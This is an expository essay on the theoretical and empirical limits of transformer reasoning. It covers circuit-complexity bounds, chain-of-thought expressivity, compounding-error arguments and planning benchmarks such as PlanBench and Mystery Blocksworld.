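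David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to levels of precision far beyond what anyone could compute with in practice. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for fixed precision. If the number of bits stays the same while the input grows, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. No AC0 circuit family can tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even for strings of every length. This limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and real networks do have a fixed number of bits, but the theorem doesn't establish how long a string must be before a given network fails.

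### Shuffling five cups

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem rules out a problem only if it lies outside TC0. The standard example is composing permutations of five objects. Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and each instruction rearranges them. The instruction 5 1 2 3 4 moves the cup in fifth place to first place, the cup in first place to second place, and so on.

| Instruction | Order of the cups afterwards |
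|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | 2 3 1 5 4 |
| 1 3 2 4 5 | 2 1 3 5 4 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 4 2 1 3 5 |

Carrying out 1,000 instructions in order takes 1,000 dependent steps. A shallower method merges neighboring instructions in pairs, all at the same time, then merges the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of instructions, which puts the problem in NC1.

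In 1986 David Barrington proved that no problem in NC1 is harder than deciding whether a list of such instructions returns the cups to their original order, because very shallow circuits can translate any NC1 problem into this one. His proof needs a set of rearrangements that mathematicians call non-solvable, which requires at least five objects. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length.

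Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, which is what guessing one of five numbers would give. The networks solved the task well when they wrote out the order of the cups after each instruction. To test whether the written steps helped only by providing more information in training, the researchers also trained networks to predict the order after every instruction without being able to read their own predictions back. These networks did much worse than those that could, especially when they had few layers. On a problem inside TC0, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, even shallow networks trained this way did well unless the lists were very long.

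The experiment agrees with the theory, but the theorem alone can't explain a failure on a list of ordinary length. If a network needed two layers for each round of merging, 64 layers would allow 32 rounds, enough for about 4 billion instructions. A deep network that fails on a few dozen instructions either has not learned the shallow method or has layers too narrow to carry it out.

Merrill and Sabharwal name other problems that a single pass cannot solve for inputs of every size, such as solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string. Each result depends on a conjecture, which for these two is that TC0 differs from P.

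### Multiplication is inside the limit

William Hesse's work from 2001 shows that TC0 contains the multiplication of whole numbers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one pass to fail at multiplication, however many digits the numbers have. This fits Dziri and colleagues' remark that transformers can express all the tasks they tested.

Li and colleagues also proved a converse. Transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 in one pass if their width can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. A real model's width is fixed, so this result doesn't guarantee that any one model could multiply numbers of unlimited length.

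### Composing two functions in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, found a limit that involves definite sizes and no conjecture. They consider a prompt that lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n mothers, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

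H × (d + 1) × p < n × log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each.

The proof imagines three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know whom Grace will name, so she has to send Xavier enough information to look up any of the n mothers. If there are n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists of the mothers' professions, and identifying the right one takes n × log₂ n bits.

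An attention head takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. The sentences about professions contribute d sums to that average and one more to the total of the weights, and each sum has p bits. Together, the H heads can carry H × (d + 1) × p bits of Faye's message. If that is too few to distinguish every possible list of professions, two different lists must produce the same message, and the layer will give a wrong answer for at least one of them.

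For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The right side exceeds this at about 14,350 people. With 20,000 people, the professions take about 285,750 bits to describe. A second part of the theorem then guarantees that the layer gets at least 10% of the questions wrong when the lists and questions are random. This minimum approaches one third as the lists grow but never exceeds it.

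The function composition proof depends little on composition. Peng and colleagues point out that the list of mothers plays almost no part in it, and that the same argument covers a prompt that lists many birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", provided the answer must come at the last token. In both cases, a head has to summarise the list without information about which entry the question needs. A second layer removes this difficulty, because the first layer can fetch Helen's name and the second can then use it to find her profession.

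Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for models with several layers. They suspect that real models have the same weakness, but their evidence is a handful of wrong answers that they call anecdotal. The theorem does not explain why models failed at two-hop questions in the tests described earlier, because those models have many layers and most of the questions relied on facts from training instead of facts in the prompt.

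A further theorem concerns repeated composition, such as finding John's mother's mother's mother. A single layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to the square root of n / (H × d × p). With the constant from Peng and colleagues' proof and the sizes above, this bound stays below one step until the list has about 2 billion entries. A model that writes down each ancestor in turn needs about one step per generation. The theorem shows only that a single layer can't always use far fewer steps than that, not that written steps fail.

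### How power grows with the number of written steps

In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that written steps let a transformer solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, that it probably can't solve without them. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* addresses the more general question of which problems written steps let a transformer solve. Li and colleagues reached a similar answer with somewhat different assumptions.

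| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC0, on Li and colleagues' assumptions |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once, including the cup problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
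| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that a computer with unlimited memory can compute |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because there are few possible chains. For an input of 1,000 tokens, it is about ten steps, and if each step is a 0 or a 1, ten steps can form only 1,024 chains. A circuit can test all of them at once and keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have written. This makes the circuit about a thousand times wider but hardly any deeper. With 1,000 steps, the number of chains has 302 digits, which is far too many to test this way.

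The model can solve the cup problem in a linear number of steps by writing the order of the cups after each instruction. Each new token then depends only on the previous order and the next instruction, and there are only 120 possible orders.

The proof that transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many steps relies on their ability to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The text doesn't include the tape, so the network adds up all the earlier movements to calculate the machine's position, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it wrote. A problem that takes n³ steps on a Turing machine therefore takes about n³ tokens.

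Second, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the number of operations needed to produce t tokens is roughly proportional to (n + t)². If t is at most a fixed power of n, so is the number of operations, and the problem must be in P.

Li and colleagues instead have the model imitate a circuit, writing the value of one gate per token. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when its first input is 0 and its second is 1. Given those inputs, the model writes 1 for "not the first input", then reads that 1 along with the second input and writes 1 for the answer. The method works only if the model can read its earlier results. According to Li and colleagues, this explains why other researchers had found that a model prompted to write a row of dots, as long as the working would have been, did no better than one that answered directly.

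These constructions contradict any claim that writing one token after another prevents a transformer from carrying out long multiplication or dynamic programming, because suitable weights exist for both. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. Their construction also needs a small change to the standard design and idealised attention, which averages over the best-matching positions and ignores all others. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, the kind used in practice, can also imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens they write.

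### How many steps does a problem need?

Theorems about what transformers can do with written steps don't establish the minimum number of steps needed. *Reasoning about Reasoning* notes that few lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are known. Several come from *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, in which Amiri and colleagues (2025) study transformers whose attention heads each read from a single position. For these transformers, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for multiplication, for finding a median, and for telling whether a string has an odd number of ones. To decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links without loops, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. With 1,000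 points and 10,000 links, that product is about 100,000, but the theorem doesn't specify what fraction or multiple of it a model needs.

Multiplication appears here even though TC0 contains it, because these networks are weaker than real transformers. A head that reads one position can't count or average. Without written steps, the networks can solve only problems in AC0, which doesn't contain multiplication. The lower bounds therefore don't carry over to softmax attention. Amiri and colleagues were partly responding to experiments in which ordinary transformers seemed to need a scratchpad even for problems in TC0, but training difficulties could also explain those results.

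For each of these problems, the researchers also found a method that comes close to the lower bound. Their method for multiplication needs a chain of thought whose length grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. The working for long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so a model could in principle write far less than a pupil would.

More layers can replace written steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* credits Merrill and Sabharwal with a 2025 proof that a looped transformer repeating its layers about log n times can solve problems that a transformer writing about log n steps cannot. The cup problem suggests why, since each repetition can merge every pair of instructions at once, while a written step adds only one token. The required depth grows slowly, from 10 repetitions for a thousand instructions to 20 for a million.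 But the TC0 theorem covers only transformers of fixed depth, so it does not apply to a network whose depth grows even this slowly.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve strictly more problems with r(n)^(1+ε) written steps than with r(n) steps, for any ε above zero, provided r(n) is at least n and grows reasonably smoothly. For example, some problem is solvable with n^2.01 steps but not with any number of steps proportional to n². The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

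The proof by contradiction assumes that n^2.01 steps could solve no more problems than n² steps. Adding meaningless symbols to the input makes it longer without making the problem harder, and Le and colleagues use this to show that the same equality would hold for a slightly higher power. Repeating the argument raises the power until n¹⁸ steps could solve no more problems than n². But a 1965 theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time. Together with known translations between computing time and written steps, this makes the equality impossible. The proof therefore shows that some problems can be solved in n^2.01 steps but not in n². It gives no natural example of such a problem, and it doesn't cover chains shorter than the input.

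### What people have read into the proofs

The TC0 limit, the one-layer theorem and the equivalence with P are proved for the mathematical models they describe. The claim that one pass can't solve the cup problem, linear equations or similar tasks at every size depends on unproved conjectures. The papers' broader interpretations have weaker support.

Peng and colleagues proved a conditional theorem about transformers with any fixed number of layers. If certain accepted conjectures about computer memory hold, no such transformer can reliably determine in one pass whether a series of permitted moves leads from a starting point to a goal, or evaluate arbitrary circuits described in the prompt. They write that this "goes a long way towards explaining the shortcomings" that Dziri and colleagues found in their experiments, since multiplication can also be computed by a circuit.

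But evaluating an arbitrary circuit is harder than running one fixed circuit that a network could build into its weights. Multiplication is a particular task, and it is in TC0. The theorem also applies only to models that answer immediately, whereas Dziri and colleagues' models kept failing on large problems even when they wrote out their steps. Peng and colleagues describe complexity results like theirs as "mere warnings", partly because the results apply only above some unknown size.

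Transformers are easy to train at great scale because they process all positions of a text in parallel, but the same parallelism keeps their computations shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which could be an inherent weakness of building ever larger models. They called this speculative and added that the limits might even help learning. They also stated that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Reasoning models do this, so their successes don't contradict the theorem.

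### Limits for a model that may write

Written steps don't remove every limit in principle, because the number of steps has to grow with the computing time a problem requires. An ordinary computer can simulate t written steps on an input of length n in roughly (n + t)² operations, so a problem that needs n⁴ operations needs a chain of at least about n² tokens. Ignoring constant factors, that is a million tokens for an input of 1,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. By Le and colleagues' theorem, no token budget that grows as a fixed power of the input's length is enough for every problem in P.

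Some problems are probably outside P. Logic puzzles of unlimited size can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Unless P equals NP, a possibility that most complexity theorists reject, no transformer can solve every such puzzle with a chain of thought whose length is a fixed power of the puzzle's size. Ordinary computer programs face the same limit, which concerns the worst cases. Peng and colleagues note that programs solve some very large satisfiability problems in practice. The five-house puzzles that GPT-4 failed in 2023 are far too small for this limit to explain the failure.

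All the results about written steps also assume that the network writes the correct token every time. When it imitates a Turing machine, one wrong movement changes the machine's position at every later step. The proofs show that a long enough chain can solve the problem, but not how often a real model would complete one without a mistake.

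## Must errors accumulate until long reasoning fails?

Even if a model can write as many tokens as a problem needs, one mistake may spoil the answer. In 2023 Yann LeCun argued that such mistakes doom every language model that writes one token at a time. Dziri and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from two mathematical propositions. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the conclusions depend on the assumption that models almost never recover from a mistake.

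### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT, pictured all possible answers as a branching tree, with a branch for each token that the model could write next. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

This probability falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He added on Twitter that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while preserving their fluency.

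LeCun (2024) showed the same slide in a Harvard lecture also titled *Objective-Driven AI*. In September 2025, a year after the release of o1-preview, he repeated at New York University that these models are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula works for reasoning steps as well as tokens. Small differences in accuracy per step have large effects:

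| Accuracy per step | Correct after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can reason for about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. But at any fixed error rate above zero, it will still fail when the reasoning is long enough.

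*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

A constant error rate is unlikely, because most tokens in an answer are easy. Suppose only 20 tokens in a 2,000-token answer involve a real decision, and the model gets each of those right 99% of the time and the rest right every time. The whole answer is then correct 82% of the time. If all 2,000 tokens carried a 1% risk, it would be correct about once in 500 million attempts.

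LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But if e is the chance of going wrong at a token when everything before it is right, the formula doesn't require independence, because the probabilities multiply either way.

Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. One wrong token makes the answer incorrect if the working must contain no mistakes, but if only the final result matters, a model can write that 7 × 9 is 62, correct this to 63, and still reach 343. Its answer then stays in the tree of correct answers, so e is the chance of a mistake that the model will never repair, which may be much smaller than the chance of any mistake. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objected that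 a model that writes out its reasoning can revise a wrong estimate, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

### Two propositions about compounding errors

Dziri and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 concerns n calculations that don't depend on one another, followed by a step that combines the results. Long multiplication is an example, because multiplying by an n-digit number means working out n rows and adding them up. The proposition assumes that the model gets each row wrong with probability ε, that these errors are independent, and that the addition is always right.

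All n rows are then right with probability (1 − ε)^n. Otherwise the total can be right only if the mistakes cancel out. For 47 × 36, the rows are 282 and 1,410, but a model that wrote 292 and 1,400 would still get 1,692. If c_n is an upper limit on the probability of such a coincidence, then

P(correct) < (1 − ε)^n + c_n × (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

For multiplication, c_n shrinks exponentially as the number of rows grows, so the model's accuracy tends to zero.

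This is true for any ε above zero, but it doesn't determine how large the numbers must be before a model fails. A model with an error rate of 1% per row gets all nine rows of a 9-digit multiplication right 91% of the time, and one with an error rate of 0.1% does so 99% of the time.

Proposition 4.2 concerns chains in which each step takes the previous result as its input, so it is more directly relevant to reasoning depth. Dziri and colleagues apply it to the dynamic-programming task, multiplication by a single digit, and the logic puzzles. Here ε is the probability that the model gets a step wrong when its input is right, and c is an upper limit on the probability that a step gives the correct value when its input is wrong.

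Let s_n be the probability that the value after n steps is correct. This can happen in two ways:

- The previous value was correct and the model performed the step correctly, which has probability (1 − ε)·s_(n−1).
- The previous value was wrong but the step gave the correct value anyway, which has probability at most c·(1 − s_(n−1)).

Adding these gives

s_n ≤ (1 − ε)·s_(n−1) + c·(1 − s_(n−1)) = (1 − ε − c)·s_(n−1) + c

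To shorten the formula, write b for 1 − ε − c. After the first step, the value is correct with probability 1 − ε. Applying the inequality again and again from there gives

s_n ≤ b^(n−1)·(1 − ε) + c·(1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−2))

The sum in the last brackets equals (1 − b^(n−1)) / (1 − b), and 1 − b is the same as c + ε. Therefore

s_n ≤ c/(c + ε) + b^(n−1)·(1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The proposition assumes that c + ε is less than 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. As n grows, b^(n−1) approaches 0, so accuracy in the limit is at most c/(c + ε).

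Dziri and colleagues prove this version in their appendix. In the informal version in the main text, a misprint drops one term from the formula. As printed, the formula implies that failure becomes certain in the long run even for a model that usually recovers from its mistakes.

### How much recovery changes the bound

The expression c/(c + ε) gives the long-run share of steps at which a model is right. A model with an error rate ε of 1% makes a mistake about once every 100 steps. If its chance c of recovering at each later step is 0.0001, a mistake lasts about 10,000 steps, so the model is right for about 100 steps in every 10,100, or 1% of the time. If c is 0.2, a mistake lasts about five steps, and the model is right for about 100 steps in every 105, or 95% of the time.

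| Largest possible chance of recovery per step (c) | Highest possible accuracy after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All four rows use an error rate of 1%. With no recovery, Proposition 4.2 gives LeCun's formula. With frequent recovery, accuracy levels off instead of falling to zero.

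A high bound allows high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Since c is only an upper limit, a model with a bound of 95% might never recover from an error, and then its accuracy would still fall to zero. The bound equals the actual accuracy only if the model recovers with probability exactly c at every step.

The prediction of rapid failure therefore depended on c being far smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues argued that a step with a wrong input can produce the right value only by chance. Performing the step correctly on a wrong input normally gives a wrong output, so the model must make another mistake, which has probability ε, and that mistake must happen to produce the right value. If there are 1,000 possible values and mistakes are spread evenly among them, c is about ε/1,000, and long-run accuracy is at most about 0.1%.

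This reasoning doesn't fit all of their own tasks, because some steps give the right result even after an earlier mistake. In the earlier dynamic-programming example, the best sums for the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 are, from right to left, 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Suppose the model writes 1 instead of the initial 2. The next sum is still 5, because taking the number 5 is better than skipping it. The sum after that is also 5, because it carries over the one before. The remaining sums and the final answer are right too. Dziri and colleagues' formal version treats every stored sum as part of the state, so it counts the wrong 1 as a permanent error, even though it doesn't affect the answer.

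Their error counts also make it doubtful that c was negligible in the puzzles and the dynamic-programming task, though they don't give a value for c. Restoration errors, in which a wrong computation reaches a correct value, were common in both tasks, and they are the kind of event that c limits.

A model can also recover from an error without luck, because the question and all the earlier steps stay in its context. It can redo a calculation, compare the results, and continue from the corrected value. Dziri and colleagues thought that producing words greedily, one after another, "constrains their error recovery capability", and the fixed scratchpads in their experiments left little room for corrections. Reasoning models, whose training rewards reaching the right answer, do go back and correct errors.

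Checking uses tokens, and a model that doubts a correct value may replace it with a wrong one. If checking raised the chance of recovery to 0.2 but also raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, the long-run bound would be 80%, compared with 95% if the error rate had stayed at 1%. Voting on each step, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, mainly lowers the error rate, because it stops most mistakes before later steps can use them.

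Dziri and colleagues also describe the chain in terms of valid and invalid states, with some probability of moving from each to the other. Miranda proposes the same kind of model as an alternative to LeCun's formula. He also proposes a test, which would measure how success changes with length when a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, inspects a language model's output and the model can try again after an error. He reports no results.

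### Errors that come from training

LeCun's argument assumes a model that nearly always predicts the right next token but occasionally makes a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that such a model may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out. A program that checked the model's output and backed up after each mistake might then fix the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan were more worried that training might never produce an accurate model.

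Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct tokens before it. When it later generates text, it has to rely on its own earlier tokens instead. Teacher forcing can also reveal too much of the answer during training.

Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a path-finding task. Several separate paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The prompt lists their links in random order, and the model must write out the path that ends at a given goal. If the paths are 7 → 12 → 30 and 7 → 45 → 8, and the goal is 8, the correct answer is 7, 45, 8.

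The only difficult token is 45, because choosing it requires looking ahead to where the path leads. In training, the model is given 7 and 45 before it has to predict 8, so it can look up the link that starts with 45. This shortcut works for every token except 45. Once the model has learned it, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to find the real solution, which is to trace the path backwards from the goal.

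The researchers used up to 200,000 examples to train each of several models, including GPT-2 Large and models built on Mamba, a non-transformer design. The test problems had the same number and length of paths as the training problems. With d paths to choose from, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers trained models to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Working backwards takes no planning because only one link leads into each point.

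In these failures, the model goes wrong at its first choice and then follows the chosen path correctly. The failures therefore don't come from accumulating errors, and a longer path need not make them worse. The location of the first mistake can distinguish the two kinds of failure. If errors accumulate at a constant rate, first mistakes should appear throughout the answer, whereas a gap left by training produces them at the same kind of step every time.

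Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no added checking can recover a plan from a model that has failed in this way. That seems too strong for their own task. If the model picks a path at random and follows it correctly, a program can check whether the path ends at the goal and, if not, sample another. With five paths, this would take five attempts on average. A model could also write out the path backwards before giving its answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the difficult token requires a hidden chain of thought, the reversed path, which their training examples did not show before the answer.

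### Adding numbers for 2,000 steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a simple plan without a mistake. They begin with the same assumptions as LeCun: accuracy per step, p, is constant, and the model never corrects itself. The number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 139 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that long answers must fail, while Sinha and colleagues use it to argue that small gains in accuracy are worth having.

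Their experiment removes the need for planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −40 and "river" is 7, the totals after each word are 12, −28 and −21. The model has the plan and the numbers, so a wrong total means it carried out the plan incorrectly.

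With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was too optimistic for these models.

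The extra errors could have come from the text's growing length or from the mistakes already in it. To find out, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

Larger models did better when the history contained no errors, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length was no longer much of a problem for them. But models did worse as the number of errors in the history grew, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. They also found the effect in more realistic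 tests, such as shopping on a simulated website.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They may also have approached each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, which gives some support to the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

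The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn to find the most words they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. The last column below gives the error rate that the horizon formula implies for each result.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy or better | Implied error rate per step |
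|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are rates of uncorrected errors. A model that made ten times as many mistakes but repaired nine out of ten would have about the same rate, so the table doesn't show whether a model made few mistakes or repaired most of them.

A solver can compute a running total by adding the numbers in separate groups and then combining the groups, so 2,176 steps do not amount to a reasoning depth of 2,176. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn task can be done in parallel. Success on it is therefore good evidence that models can do many simple steps reliably, but weaker evidence that they can follow a long chain in which each step depends on the one before.

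### Evidence from longer tasks

METR's tests of practical work, mostly in software, show a similar increase in task length. In January 2026 its 50% time horizons, again measured in human working time, were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729 minutes). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The increase is compatible with exponential decay, which still fits the results on some benchmarks from 2026. Under exponential decay, and on the central estimates, cutting the error rate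 per minute of work by a factor of 70 to 90 would be enough to extend GPT-4's horizon to Claude Opus 4.5's. LeCun had allowed that training could reduce e, so these results don't refute his formula. But they show how far the problem can shrink without the redesign he called for, since these models still write one token after another.

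## Were the claims that language models cannot plan borne out?

The claims largely held for models released before September 2024. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University said that language models cannot plan, and GPT-4 failed about two thirds of small tasks that an ordinary planning program solves in a fraction of a second. The claims hold up much less well for the strongest reasoning models. In a comparison revised in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more tasks than any of three leading planning programs.

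### A four-step plan and how a program checks it

A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a list of permitted actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which change what is true afterwards. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

In Blocksworld, the most common example, one hand moves blocks around on a table. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing sits on top of it. Suppose a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red.

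| Step | Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift yellow off orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | Put yellow on the table | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
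| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

To check a plan, a program keeps a list of everything that is currently true. Before each action, it checks that the action's preconditions are on the list. If one is missing, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it updates the list. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is true. A plan that started with step 3 would fail because orange would still have yellow on top of it. Planning researchers often use a checker called VAL, which reads tasks and plans in PDDL, the field's standard notation.

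A task usually has more than one valid plan. When GPT-4 tried this task, it also took red off blue unnecessarily, so its plan had six actions instead of four. The plan still passed. Accepting any valid plan is called satisficing planning, while optimal planning requires the best one by some measure, such as length.

### The group's claims from 2022 to 2024

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, June 2022) tested GPT-3 on 500 Blocksworld tasks, with solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 produced three valid plans.

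One task in a related test was to build a tower of seven blocks. The prompt listed the goal from the top down, as red on blue, blue on silver, and so on, and GPT-3 stacked the blocks in that order. It put red on blue, then tried to pick up blue while red was still on top of it. The tower has to be built from the bottom up, so the solver must compare the parts of the goal before making the first move. Planning researchers call this an interaction between subgoals.

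The 2022 paper has a categorical title, but in its conclusion Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that they did not claim that no language model could ever reason effectively about actions and change. The group took a firmer position in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, where Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves.

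*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarises the argument that language models cannot plan. According to this argument, the models resemble the fast, associative thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and lack the slow, deliberate kind. Reports that they could plan came from tasks whose subgoals hardly interact, or from people who kept prompting until they received a plan they liked and were therefore checking the plans themselves.

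The group therefore proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan and a separate program checks it. If the checker finds errors, it sends them back to the model, which tries again. The system releases a plan only after it passes the check, so every plan it releases is valid if the checker is sound.

### What the disguised names test

The group developed its first test into *PlanBench* (2022), a larger collection it later used to test GPT-4. The main set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks that need 2 to 16 actions. Given one solved example, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34.3% of the tasks, compared with 6.8% for InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

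The researchers also asked the models to judge finished plans. If a plan was faulty, the model had to name either the first impossible action and a missing precondition, or a part of the goal that the plan failed to reach. GPT-4 did this correctly 58.6% of the time, which was better than its planning. But a checker that is wrong about four times in ten can't guarantee that a plan is correct, so this result supports the group's claim about checking.

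Blocksworld appears in many textbooks, and everyday words like "pick up" and "table" carry information about what is possible. To find out how much the models relied on this, the researchers changed only the names. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". Attacking an object requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for a clear block, a block on the table and an empty hand. The four-step plan above becomes feast, succumb, attack, overcome. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, because it doesn't use the meaning of names.

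GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3% with the misleading words and to 2% with the random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success on the plain version probably came from pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

That inference is a little hasty, because some of the drop may come from the difficulty of reading the puzzle. A person who had to remember that "planet" means "on the table" would also make more mistakes. The group later tested this by adding a full translation to the prompt and suggesting that GPT-4 use it. Its score rose only to 10%, so the vocabulary probably wasn't the whole problem, though GPT-4 still had to translate its answer back.

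The researchers also compared the lengths of the tasks GPT-4 solved with the lengths of all the tasks, and found that it was not reliably better at the short ones. If its failures came from a cap on depth, or from errors that accumulate step by step, it should have done better on the short tasks.

They also scored GPT-4's plans under looser rules. One change allowed any action at any time, and the other ignored everything an action makes false. With both changes, a plan passes if it contains an action that brings about each missing part of the goal, in any order. Many of GPT-4's plans still failed because they lacked an action the goal plainly required, such as putting orange on red, which is a more basic mistake than losing track of a long sequence.

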